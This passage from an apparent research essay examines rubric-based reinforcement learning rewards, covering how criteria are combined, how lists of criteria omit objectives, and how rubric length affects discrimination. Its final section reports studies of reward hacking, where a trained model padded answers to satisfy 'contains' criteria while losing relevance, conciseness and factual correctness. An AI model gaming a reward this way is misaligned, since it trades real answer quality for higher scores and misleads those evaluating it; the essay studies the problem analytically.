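The geometric mean limits how far strong subclaims can make up for a weak one, which makes sense because one garbled subclaim can make the verdict on the whole sentence wrong. Within a subclaim, the criteria still compensate for one another, so a subclaim that adds an ungrounded fact can keep most of its score. Magomere and colleagues add this reward to rewards for format and agreement with the fact-checker, all weighted equally. The trained model beat its untrained version by 2.6 percentage points, but that gain reflects the whole training method, not the geometric mean alone.

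### How much a list leaves out

No rule for combining criteria can make up for a missing one. Bond and colleagues found that people omit about half of their own objectives. They ran three studies in which business students listed their objectives, then ticked the relevant ones on a master list of 28 to 31 and matched them to what they had written.

| Participants | Decision | Relevant objectives | Missing from own list |
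|---|---|---|---|
| 62 MBA students | Business school | 13.6 | 7.6 |
| 70 executive MBA students | Business school | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| 28 MBA students | Summer internship | 14.8 | 7.9 |

Students often missed objectives that they considered important. In the first study, 71% had missed at least one of their five most important objectives. In the second, 35% had missed the most important one. These students ranked the objectives a week later, so they were less likely to remember which ones they had written. The third group was choosing an internship at the time and had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through. They rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 and their own at 7.4. They gave only 2.9 to an irrelevant objective the researchers had added, so they weren't just rating everything highly.

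Keeney found the same pattern when he interviewed twelve executives about the aims of a new software company. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, but each executive had named 14 on average, and only one had named more than half.

A concrete question may help a physician think of criteria for a rubric, but the physician must also anticipate what a stranger needs, which probably doesn't make the task easier. Either way, a list that one author writes in one pass is likely to be incomplete. The executives' combined list suggests that having several people write criteria separately and then merge them would make the list more complete.

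Merging criteria brings in the same concern under different names, so someone has to remove the overlaps. Checking a rubric with 31 criteria, the most in HealthBench, means comparing 465 pairs. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for finance and law, told its experts to write criteria that cover everything without repetition, so that a model doesn't lose points twice for one mistake.

More criteria help up to a point. When Gunjal and colleagues kept only the essential criteria, the trained model's HealthBench score fell from 37.2% to 34.9%. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) examined how well HealthBench's rubrics separate original answers from versions containing hallucinations. Longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but they ranked the original answer higher less often when the scores differed. Overall discrimination improved with the first added criteria and then levelled off. This supports minimality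 in the decision analysts' sense of removing criteria that add no information, rather than capping the length of the list.

### Exploiting what the rubric omits

Bond and colleagues had no direct evidence that omitted objectives lead to worse decisions, but such evidence now exists for rubric rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using a judge that agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92% of criteria. The panel then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't.

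On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness and lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The rubrics' weights may explain this pattern. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% went to checking that statements were true or that unwanted material was absent. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76% and 23%. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

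A common check for reward hacking would miss an attribute that the rubric leaves out. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for a gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score on the same criteria. A gap can reveal that the training judge gives credit too easily, but if the rubric has no criterion for relevance, neither score will reflect it.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes a similar decline to adding up the criteria's scores. The experiments are consistent with both explanations playing a part. Regrouping the same criteria recovered only a third of the lost appropriateness, so most of the loss has some other cause. The conditions that void a group add content the original rubrics lacked, such as a ban on delaying urgent care. Removing them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5,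 about as much as it varies between training runs. Even with those conditions, answers ran to 9,800 characters, against 3,000 for the untrained model, because the group scores are still added together and a longer answer can earn more by completing more groups.
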